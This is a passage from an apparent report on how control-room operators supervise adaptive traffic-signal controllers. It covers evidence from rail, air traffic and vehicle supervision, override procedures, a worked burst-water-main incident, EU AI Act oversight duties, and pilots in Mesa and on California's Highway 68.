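- Low: the signaller set every route by hand.
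- Medium: trains followed preset paths, known as auto-routes, unless the signaller changed them.
- High: Automatic Route Setting (ARS) used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains.

After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

| | Low | Medium | High |
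|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |

During the disruption, workload rose most with ARS, by almost two points compared with about one at the other levels. Even so, workload with ARS was lower than under manual control on a normal day. Balfe and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the mental effort of getting involved again after watching the system work.

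An operator supervising adaptive signals would probably feel a similar jump when a lane closes. The first minutes would be a bad time for a long explanation. A short account of what the controller was doing just before the closure might help the operator catch up, but the experiment didn't test one. The manual condition has no real equivalent in a road control room, because an operator can't run 500 junctions by hand the way a signaller can run an entire area.

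Surprisingly, performance was not significantly lower with auto-routes than with ARS, and two signallers did better with auto-routes. Auto-routes are also easy to understand, because every train that reaches the start of one follows the same path. This gives some support for readable rules, although the experiment changed how much work the software did as well as how predictable it was.

The signallers also controlled ARS by placing electronic reminders on signals, which prevented it from setting routes there but let it continue elsewhere. Reminders are mainly safety devices, and every level of automation required some after the closure, but signallers spent far more time on them when using ARS. A traffic operator could similarly limit an adaptive controller by restricting one phase, without receiving any explanation of its decisions.

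With only six people and 30-minute sessions, the study provides limited evidence. The simulator also produced only one performance score per session, so the results can't show whether ARS still helped after the platform closed.

### Understanding and intervention in four signalling centres

Observers have also watched experienced signallers use ARS during normal work in four British signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 21 signallers, each lasting 90 minutes, and recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. The signallers then rated 19 statements about how far they understood and trusted the system.

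ARS doesn't indicate which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to decide when to step in. They spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%. Workload and traffic don't fully explain this range, because signallers at the same workstation and time of day behaved very differently.

Signallers who intervened less often trusted ARS more than those who intervened frequently, and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence didn't differ significantly. Laboratory research on trust has usually emphasised reliability and competence, whereas these results from working signallers link trust with understanding.

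Several features of the study make the link hard to interpret:

- The comparison was between eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot.
- With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, there were 57 comparisons. About three would differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Nine did, which is more than chance would suggest, but similar statements tend to rise and fall together.
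- Signallers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what ARS would do.
- Nobody judged whether each intervention was needed.

Understanding may lead people to intervene less, but people who leave the system alone may also never discover what they have misunderstood. For a city, fewer overrides would be an improvement only if operators still caught the bad decisions. The signallers agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions but mostly disagreed that it did so during disruption. A low rate of intervention may therefore be appropriate in normal conditions and still be a poor guide to what happens during disruption.

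The finding strengthens the case for showing the next phase. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier research based on interviews and fieldwork, in which the effort of anticipating the automation seemed to add to signallers' mental workload. Anticipation is harder for traffic operators because a learned signal policy can change phase every five seconds, and they have no equivalent of the published timetable that signallers can compare with the software's choices.

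### Imperfect advice in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have less time to recover from bad advice, and an error can cost lives. Balfe and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which experienced controllers used software that detected potential conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance only when it identified every conflict correctly.

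That standard is probably too strict for traffic signals. If an alarm misses a neglected side road, drivers wait longer, but the hard limits still prevent conflicting greens. The experiment also tested warnings rather than explanations, so it can't show whether giving controllers reasons would have helped them notice the software's mistakes.

A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, cited by Morar and by Balfe and colleagues, offers a more general rule of thumb. It found that automated aids less than about 70% reliable are often worse than none. But reliability can be misleading when faults are rare. Suppose 1% of signal decisions are faulty, and a warning appears for 70% of the faulty decisions and 5% of the sound ones. The warning software is right about 95% of decisions, but only one warning in eight points to a real fault, so operators would experience the aid as usually wrong.

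According to Balfe and colleagues, a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found that experienced pilots monitored the automation's settings less than they monitored basic flight information such as speed and altitude. Traffic operators may similarly watch queues and overlook a small label showing that a junction has switched to its fallback plan. If operators need to know about the switch, it should trigger an alert.

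### An alert for stationary vehicles

People who supervise automated vehicles remotely have to tell whether a stopped vehicle is waiting normally or needs help, much as traffic operators have to tell whether a long red light is deliberate or a fault.

In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell designed a display showing how likely a vehicle was to need help. When the vehicle stopped, a timer started, and a visual alert appeared after 10 seconds. In an experiment, the alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

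The display showed the vehicle's status but not why it had stopped. It may have worked by giving people a clear point at which to start worrying, so they didn't step in after a few seconds. As with the signallers, though, fewer interventions are an improvement only if people still make the necessary ones.

The alarm described earlier, for a side road that has gone three minutes without a green, is based on the same idea. The 10-second threshold wouldn't work at traffic signals, because vehicles normally stop at a red light. At 500 two-phase junctions with 90-second cycles, an alert 10 seconds into every red would sound about 40,000 times an hour. The threshold should depend on the usual wait at each junction.

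### What carries over to traffic signals

The differences between these jobs affect how useful an explanation could be. The traffic signal entry uses the control room described earlier, which has 500 junctions per operator.

| Work | Time available | What one person supervises | Cost of an error | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Seconds to decide whether to wait, minutes for most faults | 500 junctions | Mostly delay and blocked junctions | Can override, within the agency's rules |
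| Ramp-metering experiments | No deadline, but instructions to be quick | One ramp at a time | None in the laboratory | Final say on every recommendation |
| Rail signalling | Until the train needs its route | One area of railway | Mostly delay, because interlocking prevents conflicting routes | Can set routes, restrict ARS or turn it off |
| Air traffic control | Until aircraft come too close | Aircraft in one area | Possible collision | Directs pilots |
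| Remote vehicle supervision | From the moment a vehicle stops or has a problem | One or more vehicles | Delay, or danger if the vehicle stops in a bad place | Can intervene in the vehicle's operation |

Rail is the closest match to traffic signal control in the operators' authority and the consequences of their actions. Signallers step in occasionally, their equipment prevents the most dangerous mistakes, and they can restrict the software in one place while it keeps running elsewhere. Rail is a poor match in scale, because a signaller who knows every junction on one stretch of railway can come to understand ARS over years, whereas a traffic operator may rarely look at most of the 500 road junctions.

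The ramp-metering experiments are the closest in subject to adaptive signals, but their conditions least resemble those in a control room. Participants received one recommendation at a time and had nothing else to do, whereas the hard part of an operator's job is often noticing which junction needs attention.

The number of alerts therefore matters much more than the time it takes to read a reason. In the earlier SPOT example, an operator would need nine and a half hours to judge one hour's 3,600 labels at 9.5 seconds each, or six hours without reasons. If good alarms reduced the number to 12 an hour, reasons would add only 42 seconds of work per hour. That seems acceptable when a queue may take several minutes to block the next junction.

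### Which disagreements the evidence narrows

Most of the evidence that explanations help people comes from users other than control-room operators. Passengers in Goldman and colleagues' simulated drives reported fewer misunderstandings when they were given explanations, and people checking a robot's route judged it better when they saw the alternatives. But the ramp-metering students took longer when they were given reasons and were no more accurate. Explanations also made people solving word puzzles more willing to accept recommendations, but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. None of these people were supervising a busy network, so the results don't settle whether explanations would help in a control room.

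The evidence narrows the dispute about what an operator should see first. Combining the map, readings and camera saved time without a clear loss of accuracy, and a simple timer with an alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Supporters of all four approaches could accept a display that starts with equipment status, waiting times and the camera picture. The evidence most favors the supporters of performance measures and hard limits, because neither improvement required giving operators reasons for the system's decisions.

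It also weakens one assumption behind attribution, because people may not compare the inputs on the screen even when comparing them is part of the task. Attribution could still help if the software flagged conflicts between inputs, for example when the queue length used in a decision comes from a detector whose reading differs from the camera's. That display would need its own test because it is different from a row of bars.

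The signallers' need to anticipate ARS gives some support for lookahead, but a display of the next phase would meet much of that need with little effort. The rail evidence doesn't show whether simulating a rejected phase would also help, and the air traffic result suggests that a forecast with frequent errors could make matters worse.

The good results with auto-routes offer some support for readable rules, since they weaken the argument that supervisors need the most sophisticated automation available. But the signallers already knew how auto-routes behaved. These experiments did not show that a traffic operator could use a formula during a shift, and the formula may be more useful to the engineer who changes it the next day.

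The main unresolved disagreement is over whether a reason improves an operator's decisions when the screen already shows good alarms and status information. The ramp-metering experiment on reasons is the closest test of this, but its participants were students who had to fill in a form, and the reasons it gave were basic. Its result doesn't prove that reasons are useless, but a city has little basis for assuming that adding them will improve supervision.

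## When and how an operator should override

An operator has to decide when to step in and how much of the controller's work to take over. Someone watching hundreds of junctions has little time to work this out during an incident, so the city has to settle most of the procedure beforehand.

### Supervision by exception

The controller makes a new decision every 5 seconds, so if approving each one took 3 seconds, an operator could keep up with only one junction. The 500 junctions that one operator supervises in the earlier example would need 500 people.

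The practical alternative is supervision by exception, in which the controller runs on its own and the operator acts only when an alarm, a phone call or a routine check points to a problem. This works only if alarms are rare. If an operator needs 3 minutes to check each alarm and can spend half of every hour doing so, the operator can handle 10 alarms an hour. Each of the 500 junctions can therefore raise an alarm only once every 50 hours on average.

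The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Guidelines for Transportation Management Centers* (2018) advise US control rooms to reserve alarms for conditions that need immediate action. The most urgent alarms should be the most conspicuous, and operators should have specific instructions for each. Too many false alarms may lead operators to ignore real ones or respond slowly.

Operators also have trouble when the control room is quiet. According to the same guidelines, people who monitor something continuously get noticeably worse at it after about 30 minutes, and heavy automation makes them more likely to miss incidents. The guidelines' suggested remedies include varied tasks and a break of 5 to 10 minutes every 30 to 60 minutes. In the control room described earlier, two operators supervise 500 junctions each, so whenever one takes a break, the other must supervise all 1,000 and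 handle twice the alarms.

A city could vary the work by asking each operator to inspect ten of their junctions an hour. An operator with 500 junctions would take 50 hours to inspect them all, so the inspections would mostly help operators stay familiar with normal traffic.

The guidelines also recommend leaving routine operation to automation and giving operators the final decision when a system detects an incident. For traffic signals, this means that the system chooses the next phase, while an operator decides how to respond to a burst water main. Detector failures are harder to classify, because waiting for a person to respond can cause a long queue.

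### How certain an operator should be

The Federal Highway Administration asks control rooms to define how certain operators must be before they respond. A simple calculation shows why the answer should depend on the intervention. Let p be the probability that the controller is at fault, M the cost of missing a fault and N the cost of a needless override. Overriding is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (N + M)

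If a missed fault does 10 units of harm and a needless override does 1, as in the earlier trial, the operator should override when the probability of a fault is above 9%. If the only option is to suspend adaptive control at 20 junctions, a needless override might do 20 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 67%. These harm figures are invented, but operators should generally need less certainty for a small, brief intervention than for a broad one.

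Operators usually have good grounds to override in these situations:

- They know something that the controller's inputs leave out, such as a closed lane or a full exit road.
- A detector or communications link has failed and the automatic response hasn't started.
- A movement has waited longer than the city allows.
- The police or fire service needs a particular route kept clear.

An odd-looking phase isn't enough by itself, since the controller may be accepting a longer queue now to shorten it later.

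### What FHWA asks suppliers to provide

FHWA's 2012 sample requirements cover deliberate suspension of adaptive control as well as equipment failure. In each case the junctions switch to non-adaptive operation, unless the system can substitute other data for a failed detector.

| Situation | What starts the change | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Operator override | A manual command | Suspend adaptive control for one group of signals or for the whole system |
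| Scheduled suspension | A time-of-day schedule | Run non-adaptively for the scheduled period |
| Unsuitable traffic | A condition that the agency defines | Run a predefined operation while the condition lasts |
| Detector failure | The loss of a named detector, or too many failures at one junction or in a group | Use another detector or stored data, or release the signals to central control or their local schedules |
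| Communications failure | The loss of a specified link | Release the whole group to local control without waiting for an operator |
| Failure of the adaptive processor | The failure itself | Release the signals and pass all local detector readings to the junction controllers |

The response to a communications failure has to be automatic, because an operator may not be able to send commands to a junction that has lost its link. Releasing the whole group stops its other signals from coordinating with one that no longer responds.

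FHWA leaves each agency to decide how many detectors may fail before a junction stops running adaptively. In the earlier example with eight detectors per junction, a rule that suspended adaptive control after one failure would affect about a third of junctions at any time. A rule that required two failures would affect about 6%, or 29 of 500 junctions. But a single failure can matter a great deal if the detector is the only one on a side road. It is sensible to list such detectors individually, so that the failure of any one of them suspends adaptive control, and to apply the count to the rest.

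The requirements for manual override don't include an expiry time. An operator could suspend a group at rush hour and leave without restoring it, and the group could run its fallback plan for the next month and still meet the specification.

### Interventions from narrow to broad

An operator should normally choose the narrowest intervention that solves the problem. FHWA leaves each agency to decide who may make each intervention, so the last column of the table below is a suggestion.

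| Intervention | Effect | Main risk | Who should authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a limit | The controller keeps choosing phases, but within a new maximum green, for example | Somebody forgets the change and it distorts control for weeks | Operator within a preset range, signal engineer beyond it |
| Hold or call a phase | The current green continues, or another phase gets the next green | Other movements wait while the operator's attention is elsewhere | Any trained operator, for a few minutes |
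| Run a chosen plan | A stored timing plan replaces the controller's decisions | The plan doesn't suit the incident | Operator for plans on an approved list, supervisor for others |
| Suspend adaptive control for a group | Every junction in the group runs its fallback plan | Junctions that were working well lose adaptive control too | Senior operator or supervisor |
| Put signals into flashing operation | Drivers have to negotiate the junction themselves | Crashes, long delays and no walk signal for pedestrians | Supervisor with a signal engineer, except when the conflict monitor acts |

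Operators should never be able to shorten yellow, all-red or pedestrian clearance times. A command to hold or call a phase must also let those times run in full, so the lights may take several seconds to respond.

In the US, a flashing red light works like a stop sign, and a flashing yellow means drivers should proceed with caution. A busy junction handles far less traffic when its signals are flashing. Flashing operation makes sense when the signal equipment is unsafe, but it is a poor response to bad timings.

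The size of the group determines how broad a suspension is. FHWA's requirements allow a group to contain a single signal and let users redraw its boundaries, so a city can make suspension fairly precise if it plans for this when buying the system.

In the Federal Highway Administration's example of job roles, new operators report sudden congestion, experienced operators decide on a plan, and supervisors implement it. That may be too slow when a queue blocks the next junction within minutes, which is the reason to let operators start approved plans themselves.

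### A burst water main

In this invented incident, a water main bursts at 13:18 and closes one of the example junction's two main-road lanes just before the stop line. Cars have to pass in the other lane, so a main-road green releases one car every 4 seconds instead of every 2. A car still arrives every 5 seconds on the main road and every 15 on the side road. The detectors can count at most six cars in each lane.

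At 13:20 an alarm goes off because the closed lane's detector has registered no cars for two minutes. The most useful explanation is the equipment status, which shows that the detector has passed its self-test. An operator who has seen many broken detectors may still assume this one is broken too and send a technician. The Federal Highway Administration advises operators to look for evidence against their first theory, which here means checking the camera image.

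At 13:22 the camera shows water across the road and about 20 cars in the open lane. An attribution display would help here because it shows the readings behind the controller's choice, which are 6 cars on the main road and 10 on the side road. By the formula used earlier, the preference for main-road green is −0.75, so the side road gets the green. With the true count of 20, the preference would be about 9.2 and the main road would get the green. An override is justified because the operator has information that the controller lacks.

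Without a camera, the operator would need another source. The same guidelines suggest little extra checking for a police radio report but a lot for a phone call from the public.

#### Choosing the plan

The obvious response, suspending adaptive control and letting the fallback plan run, would make the main-road queue longer if that plan had a 90-second cycle with 56 seconds of green for the main road and 26 seconds for the side road.

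The main road now needs green 80% of the time and the side road about 13%. That leaves 7% of the cycle for two 4-second signal changes, so a cycle shorter than 120 seconds can't handle all the traffic. An engineer has prepared a 150-second plan for lane closures.

| | Fallback plan | Lane-closure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road green | 56 s | 121 s |
| Main-road cars released per cycle | 14 | 30 |
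| Main-road cars arriving per cycle | 18 | 30 |
| Side-road green | 26 s | 21 s |
| Growth of main-road queue | 160 cars an hour | About zero |

Under the fallback plan, the queue would grow from 20 cars to 40 in seven and a half minutes and block the junction 280 metres back. A lookahead explanation could show this only if somebody had added the closure to the simulation. Otherwise the forecast would assume the fallback plan could release 28 main-road cars per cycle, twice the real number.

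The operator starts the lane-closure plan at 13:24. If no stored plan had suited the incident, an engineer could have produced nearly the same timings by raising the main road's minimum green and lowering the side road's maximum green.

#### Neighbouring junctions

The new plan stops the queue from growing but doesn't clear the 20 cars already waiting, so the operator runs a matching plan at the junction upstream, which releases 25 cars per cycle towards the burst instead of 30. After four cycles, or 10 minutes, the queue at the burst has gone, and about 20 more cars are waiting upstream. Running the matching plan is worthwhile only if the upstream road has room for them. A forecast of the upstream queue would be the most useful explanation, and the operator can check it on a camera.

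The upstream junction can then release 30 cars per cycle again. There is almost no spare capacity, so the operator also puts a warning on the road signs to persuade some drivers to take another route. The downstream junction can stay under adaptive control because its detectors measure the traffic that gets through.

#### Expiry, log and handover

The water company expects to finish at 16:00. The operator sets the override to expire at 14:45, shortly after the shift changes, so that the next operator has to review it. An alert should then prompt that operator to renew or end the plan. The system should not return to adaptive control automatically, because the lane might still be closed. If nobody answers, the plan should keep running and the alert should go to a supervisor.

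The Federal Highway Administration recommends that an incident log include an identification number, the agencies involved, a detailed timeline and relevant conditions on the road. An override also needs a reason and an end time:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | 0417, example junction, main road |
| Alarm | 13:20, no cars in one lane for two minutes |
| Confirmation | 13:22, camera shows burst water main and about 20 queued cars |
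| Action | 13:24, lane-closure plan here and matching plan upstream |
| Reason | Detectors count at most 6 cars in the open lane |
| Authorised by | Operator on duty, approved plan |
| Other agencies | Water company on site, repair expected by 16:00 |
| Review | 14:45 |

The guidelines suggest a 30-minute overlap between shifts. In this case the incoming operator arrives at 14:00 and the outgoing one leaves at 14:30, so they can look at the camera and the log together. The recorded reason is the most useful explanation at handover. Attribution bars for the controller's latest preference would be misleading, because the controller isn't choosing the phases.

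#### Returning to adaptive control

When the lane reopens at 16:05, the operator checks on the camera that cars are using both lanes, and then checks that both detectors are counting them, since the water or the repair work may have damaged a loop. If the display can show which phase the controller would choose, the operator can compare its choices with the traffic for a few cycles before giving it control. Attribution should also show that the controller is using normal readings from both lanes.

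The operator then returns both junctions to adaptive control and watches them for several more cycles. FHWA's sample requirements include a limit on how much a phase's length may change from one cycle to the next, which would prevent an abrupt drop from 121 seconds of main-road green. The operator's final log entry records the time of the return and any damage the technicians need to repair.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

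The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for the oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. If a signal controller falls into that class, three articles matter most to a control room:

- Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the city to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe its capabilities, its limitations and the arrangements for human oversight.
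- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- Article 26 requires the city to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety.

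None of these articles requires a person to approve every decision. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so supervision by exception could comply if operators can notice and stop a malfunction in practice. Article 13 does not prescribe attribution, lookahead or any other method. One agency in the National Academies survey could retrieve only seven days of records, far less than Article 26 would require.

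#### Whether signal control is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that they are listed because their failure could endanger lives and seriously disrupt social and economic activity. It is less clear whether software that optimises signal timings is a safety component.

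The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May. Its examples for critical infrastructure include a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. A city should compare its own controller with that example, and with any later version of the guidelines, before assuming that the duties for high-risk systems do or don't apply.

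The general tests may classify different signal controllers differently. The European Commission's draft guidance on products says that optimising efficiency isn't in itself a safety function if failure wouldn't directly endanger people or property. That seems to describe a controller that only chooses phases, while separate equipment enforces clearance times and prevents conflicting greens. But the same guidance treats a component as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. It would be much harder to argue that a controller that keeps queues off a railway crossing only optimises efficiency.

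The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system can be classified as high-risk even if a human operator is involved, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. According to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, its Traffic Management 2.0 group had asked the European AI Office in an open letter to work with the traffic-management industry on the guidelines.

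The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, moved the deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A city that buys a controller now will probably still be using it then, so it should write the oversight duties into the contract.

#### The United States

The US has no general federal law equivalent to the AI Act's oversight duties. The closest rule for traffic signals is Rule 940, a 2001 regulation that FHWA lists among its references for adaptive systems. It requires a systems engineering analysis for federally funded traffic-technology projects. The analysis must identify the agencies' responsibilities, the system's requirements, and the procedures and resources needed to operate it.

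The EU's duties depend on how dangerous a system's failure could be, while the US rule, Rule 940, depends on who pays for the project. Rule 940 requires an agency to plan how it will run its signals, but doesn't require that operators be able to override or stop them. FHWA's sample requirements cover override, but they bind a supplier only if the agency puts them in the contract.

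## How oversight is kept current during a pilot

An override procedure written before a pilot is based on one version of the policy, one set of working detectors, one road layout and one group of staff. Any of these can change while the pilot runs, so a city has to keep revising the procedure.

### Why procedures go out of date

Retraining is the hardest change to notice because the policy picks different phases but the screens look the same. Roadworks can make an approved plan unsuitable, a failed detector can hide the queue that an alarm depends on, and a new junction changes when cars reach neighbouring junctions.

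Benekohal and Armstrong (2019), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, describe how a commercial adaptive system was introduced at six junctions in Champaign, Illinois. Installation began in late April 2015, and training took place from 11 to 14 June. The vendor updated the controller software in July, made adjustments on site in August and finished the last changes on 10 November, by which time notes from the June training were five months out of date.

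In Mesa, Arizona, most of the staff who had bought and installed an adaptive system had retired or moved to other agencies by the time of a 2012 evaluation, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Those who remained were reluctant to change its settings.

### When traffic stops resembling the training data

The robustness study by Kwesiga and colleagues shows how a learned policy can perform worse even when the equipment is working properly. They trained one policy on a single traffic pattern, A, and another on patterns A, B and C, then tested both on an invented junction in simulation, including under three patterns that neither had been trained on. They also scored how much any two patterns differed, with 0 meaning identical.

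| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the closest of A, B and C | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 11–30% less delay than actuated control | 11–32% less delay |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay on most movements | Less delay on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | More variable results | Much better than the other policy on busy movements |
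| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay than actuated control on two eastbound movements | Less delay on most movements |

The comparison was demanding because the researchers optimised the actuated signals for each test pattern, whereas a city whose traffic had suddenly changed would still be running its old timings.

The results favour varied training, but they don't show that it protects against every change in traffic. Pattern D was 0.603 away from the first policy's training data and only 0.349 away from the second's, so the second policy was never tested on traffic as unfamiliar as the first was. The second policy also delayed vehicles slightly more than actuated control did on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each, which can happen when the reward counts only total delay.

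Engineers could calculate the same difference score from each month's traffic counts and recheck the policy when the score is higher than any they have tested. The study doesn't give a safe threshold for other junctions. It also leaves out failed sensors and networks of several junctions, which a city would have to test separately.

### Stages of a pilot

The stages below are recommendations. Stepping back means returning to the previous stage, or straight to the fallback plan if there is any danger.

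| Stage | Evidence needed to proceed | When to step back | Operators' role | Documents to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Less delay than well-tuned actuated control and no excessive waits, including in unfamiliar traffic and with failed detectors | The policy fails after a change to its training or limits | Practise overrides on staged faults | Operating limits, draft override procedure |
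| Shadow running | Two weeks of valid inputs and punctual decisions, with a sample of disagreements reviewed | Inputs are missing or impossible | Note which proposed phases they would have overridden | Detector list, alarm thresholds |
| Supervised hours at a few junctions | Four weeks with waits inside the agreed limit and every override reviewed | A hard limit fails, or the fallback plan doesn't start | Watch only the pilot junctions | Override steps, approved plans, handover form |
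| Longer hours | An on/off comparison that shows no serious harm to any movement | Waits exceed the limit repeatedly, or alarms go unanswered | Supervise the pilot junctions alongside normal work | Night and event procedures, staffing |
| Expansion | An alarm rate that operators could handle at full scale | Alarms exceed that rate, or new junctions cause queues at old ones | Supervise by exception | Junction groups, contact lists, training material |

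Shadow running is a good test of data links, computing time and hard limits, because the policy works on live data without affecting anyone. It can't measure delay, though. Suppose the existing controller keeps the example junction's main road green for another 25 seconds when the policy would have switched to the side road. The policy makes a decision every 5 seconds, so the log shows five disagreements, although the policy would have made only one switch. By the fifth, the policy is responding to a side-road queue that it would already have started to clear.

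The size of the early stages is a matter of judgement. Washington, DC's transport department, DDOT, piloted a signal monitoring platform at more than 50 junctions for a year before extending it to more than 1,600. That platform only measures performance, whereas an adaptive controller can delay drivers directly, so a city has more reason to expand its use in small steps.

### Switching adaptive control off in Mesa

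An on/off comparison alternates adaptive control with conventional timings on the same roads. This avoids much of the seasonal change that distorts a comparison between, for example, April and October. In late 2012, the Federal Highway Administration tried it at five junctions in Mesa, where SCATS had been running for over a year. The city switched SCATS off on randomly chosen days and ran coordinated timings instead. The evaluation gives the total as about 30 days, but its count by day of the week adds up to 45.

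The evaluators drove test cars with GPS, detected phones and other Bluetooth devices in passing vehicles, counted traffic and collected controller logs.

| Measure | Result with SCATS, compared with coordinated timings |
|---|---|
| Average travel time on eight routes | 2–16 seconds longer on seven, 20 seconds shorter on one |
| Reliability of travel time | Mixed, with coordinated timings better on several routes |
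| Northbound arrivals on green at the critical junction, weekdays 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 15–21 percentage points lower |
| Share of green time in use | Acceptable under both |
| Time for 3,000 northbound vehicles to pass a counter | About 5% shorter |

Neither system was clearly better overall. The improvement at the counter is weaker evidence than it looks, because in light traffic the time needed to count 3,000 vehicles depends mainly on how many drivers turn up. The evaluation is also inconsistent about whether SCATS favoured northbound or southbound traffic, and its table of Bluetooth results repeats figures from the GPS table. This evidence is too weak for operators to base a procedure on either direction.

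Percentages were also misleading. On quiet Sundays at one junction, SCATS sometimes appeared more than 60% better at ending unused greens, but only one or two vehicles were arriving per green.

A test of this size can detect a large, steady difference. If average delay varies by about 10% from day to day, 30 days on and 30 days off give a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The test would probably miss rare faults, because one that occurs once every three months on average has only about a 28% chance of appearing in 30 days of adaptive control.

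For four days in November, a hardware failure in Mesa's adaptive system left the signals running without coordination, but the study's calendar still showed adaptive control as on. An evaluation should therefore take the control mode from the controller's log.

The evaluators also saw pedestrian crossings lengthen the greens for cross traffic while long queues formed on the main road. They expected SCATS to lengthen the cycle, but it didn't, and they couldn't find out why because they couldn't observe parts of its decision process. This is a rare documented case from the field in which engineers were unsure what to correct because they had no explanation.

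### The Highway 68 pilot in California

A current pilot in Monterey County, California, has documentation of its stages and staff training, though with little detail. The county's transportation agency, TAMC, authorised $1.2 million for a five-year trial of a Miovision system on State Route 68 (TAMC, 2026). The agency says the technology uses artificial intelligence, but that doesn't establish whether a learned policy chooses the phases.

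TAMC's *State Route 68 Adaptive Traffic Signal Control (ATSC) Pilot Project Update* set out a cautious start. Staff would select a range of timing parameters, the vendor would help optimise the system for a week, and the signals would then return to static timings for a week. The official start was planned for September 2025 and required approval. After that, Caltrans, the state transport department, would consider adjusting the timings when measurements indicated a need.

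The pilot started later than planned. In March 2026, TAMC's *Scenic Route 68 Corridor Update* reported that the equipment was in place and that staff training would run through April. According to Caltrans' *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, nine signals moved to adaptive control on 4 May, after months of field testing and calibration. None of the eight items on TAMC's March schedule concerns overrides or fallback drills, so the schedule is better evidence of how agencies stage a pilot than of how they revise supervision.

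GHD's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), presented on 27 May, explains that the first results came quickly because the board wanted preliminary findings and the team had to collect data before schools closed for summer. Three weeks is too short to show how the system performs in other seasons or how operators behave once they are used to it. The team later collected more field data and assessed the side streets, according to staff comments reproduced in a letter from a resident, Weaver.

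The road may also change during the trial. In TAMC's *Scenic State Route 68 Corridor Improvement Project*, staff recommend seeking construction money for three roundabouts, which would probably replace three of the nine signals. Traffic would then reach the remaining signals in a different pattern, and the instructions for managing them as a group would need rewriting.

### A month of overrides

An override log shows where the procedure and the system disagree with conditions on the street, but only if somebody investigates each entry. For every override, the log should save the detector readings, the policy's scores, the software version and whatever explanation the operator saw. An engineer can then sort the entries by asking these questions in order:

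1. Were the detector readings wrong? If so, the cause is a detector fault.
2. Was there something important that the controller couldn't observe, such as a closed lane? If so, the cause is missing information.
3. With correct and complete inputs, did the policy break the agreed waiting limit, or would another phase have worked clearly better in a simulation? If so, it was a poor decision.
4. If none of these applies, the intervention was needless.

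In a hypothetical pilot, adaptive signals run at 20 junctions for 12 hours a day over 22 weekdays. Operators receive 460 alarms, override the controller after 60 of them and dismiss the other 400.

| Cause | Overrides | Pattern in the log | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fault | 18 | 11 involve the same two side-road loops | Repair the loops, and start the fallback plan automatically when either fails |
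| Poor decision | 9 | 7 involve one left turn after 8 p.m. | Shorten its maximum wait now, and include evening traffic in the next training run |
| Missing information | 21 | 15 come from one set of roadworks | Schedule a suitable plan for the work, and have contractors report lane closures |
| Needless intervention | 12 | 9 come just before the waiting road would have got green | Display the next phase and expected wait, and use these cases in training |

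Only the left-turn problem calls for retraining. Retraining the policy on all 60 cases could teach it to give a green to roads that look empty, just because a loop detector once failed there. Operators are probably not to blame for the needless interventions, since the display didn't show them that a green was coming.

The log leaves out faults that operators missed. If the engineer reviews 100 of the month's 400 dismissed alarms and finds 3 that needed an override, operators probably missed about 12 faults among those alarms, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from 3 to about 34. Faults that never triggered an alarm need a separate check, such as a review of randomly chosen periods.

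A successful pilot may not be ready to expand. In the same month, operators received fewer than two alarms an hour from 20 junctions, which is easy to manage. At the same rate, 500 junctions would produce about 44 an hour, while the operator in the earlier calculation could handle 10. The alarm rate per junction would have to fall by more than three quarters before the system could expand to that size.

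### Version records and new tests after retraining

Each version of the policy needs a record of its training traffic, reward, hard limits, detector layout and approval date. The record should also identify the explanation software and the fallback plan in use. Miovision (2026) advertises a product that keeps a version history of timing plans and compares them side by side, but this kind of comparison is little help with two neural networks.

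A better way to compare the old and new policies is to run both on the same saved traffic states and examine the decisions that changed. If 600 of 10,000 decisions differ, and most of those involve side-road waits of over a minute, operators can learn that in one sentence.

Explanations need new tests even when the decision stays the same. At the example junction used earlier, the preference for main-road green is m/2 − s/2 + ms/48, where m and s are the numbers of cars on the main and side roads. Suppose retraining changes the formula to m/2 − s + ms/48.

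| With 12 cars on the main road and 4 on the side road | Old policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Phase chosen | Main road | Main road |
| Main-road attribution | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Side-road attribution | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Side-road cars needed for a tie | 24 | 8 |

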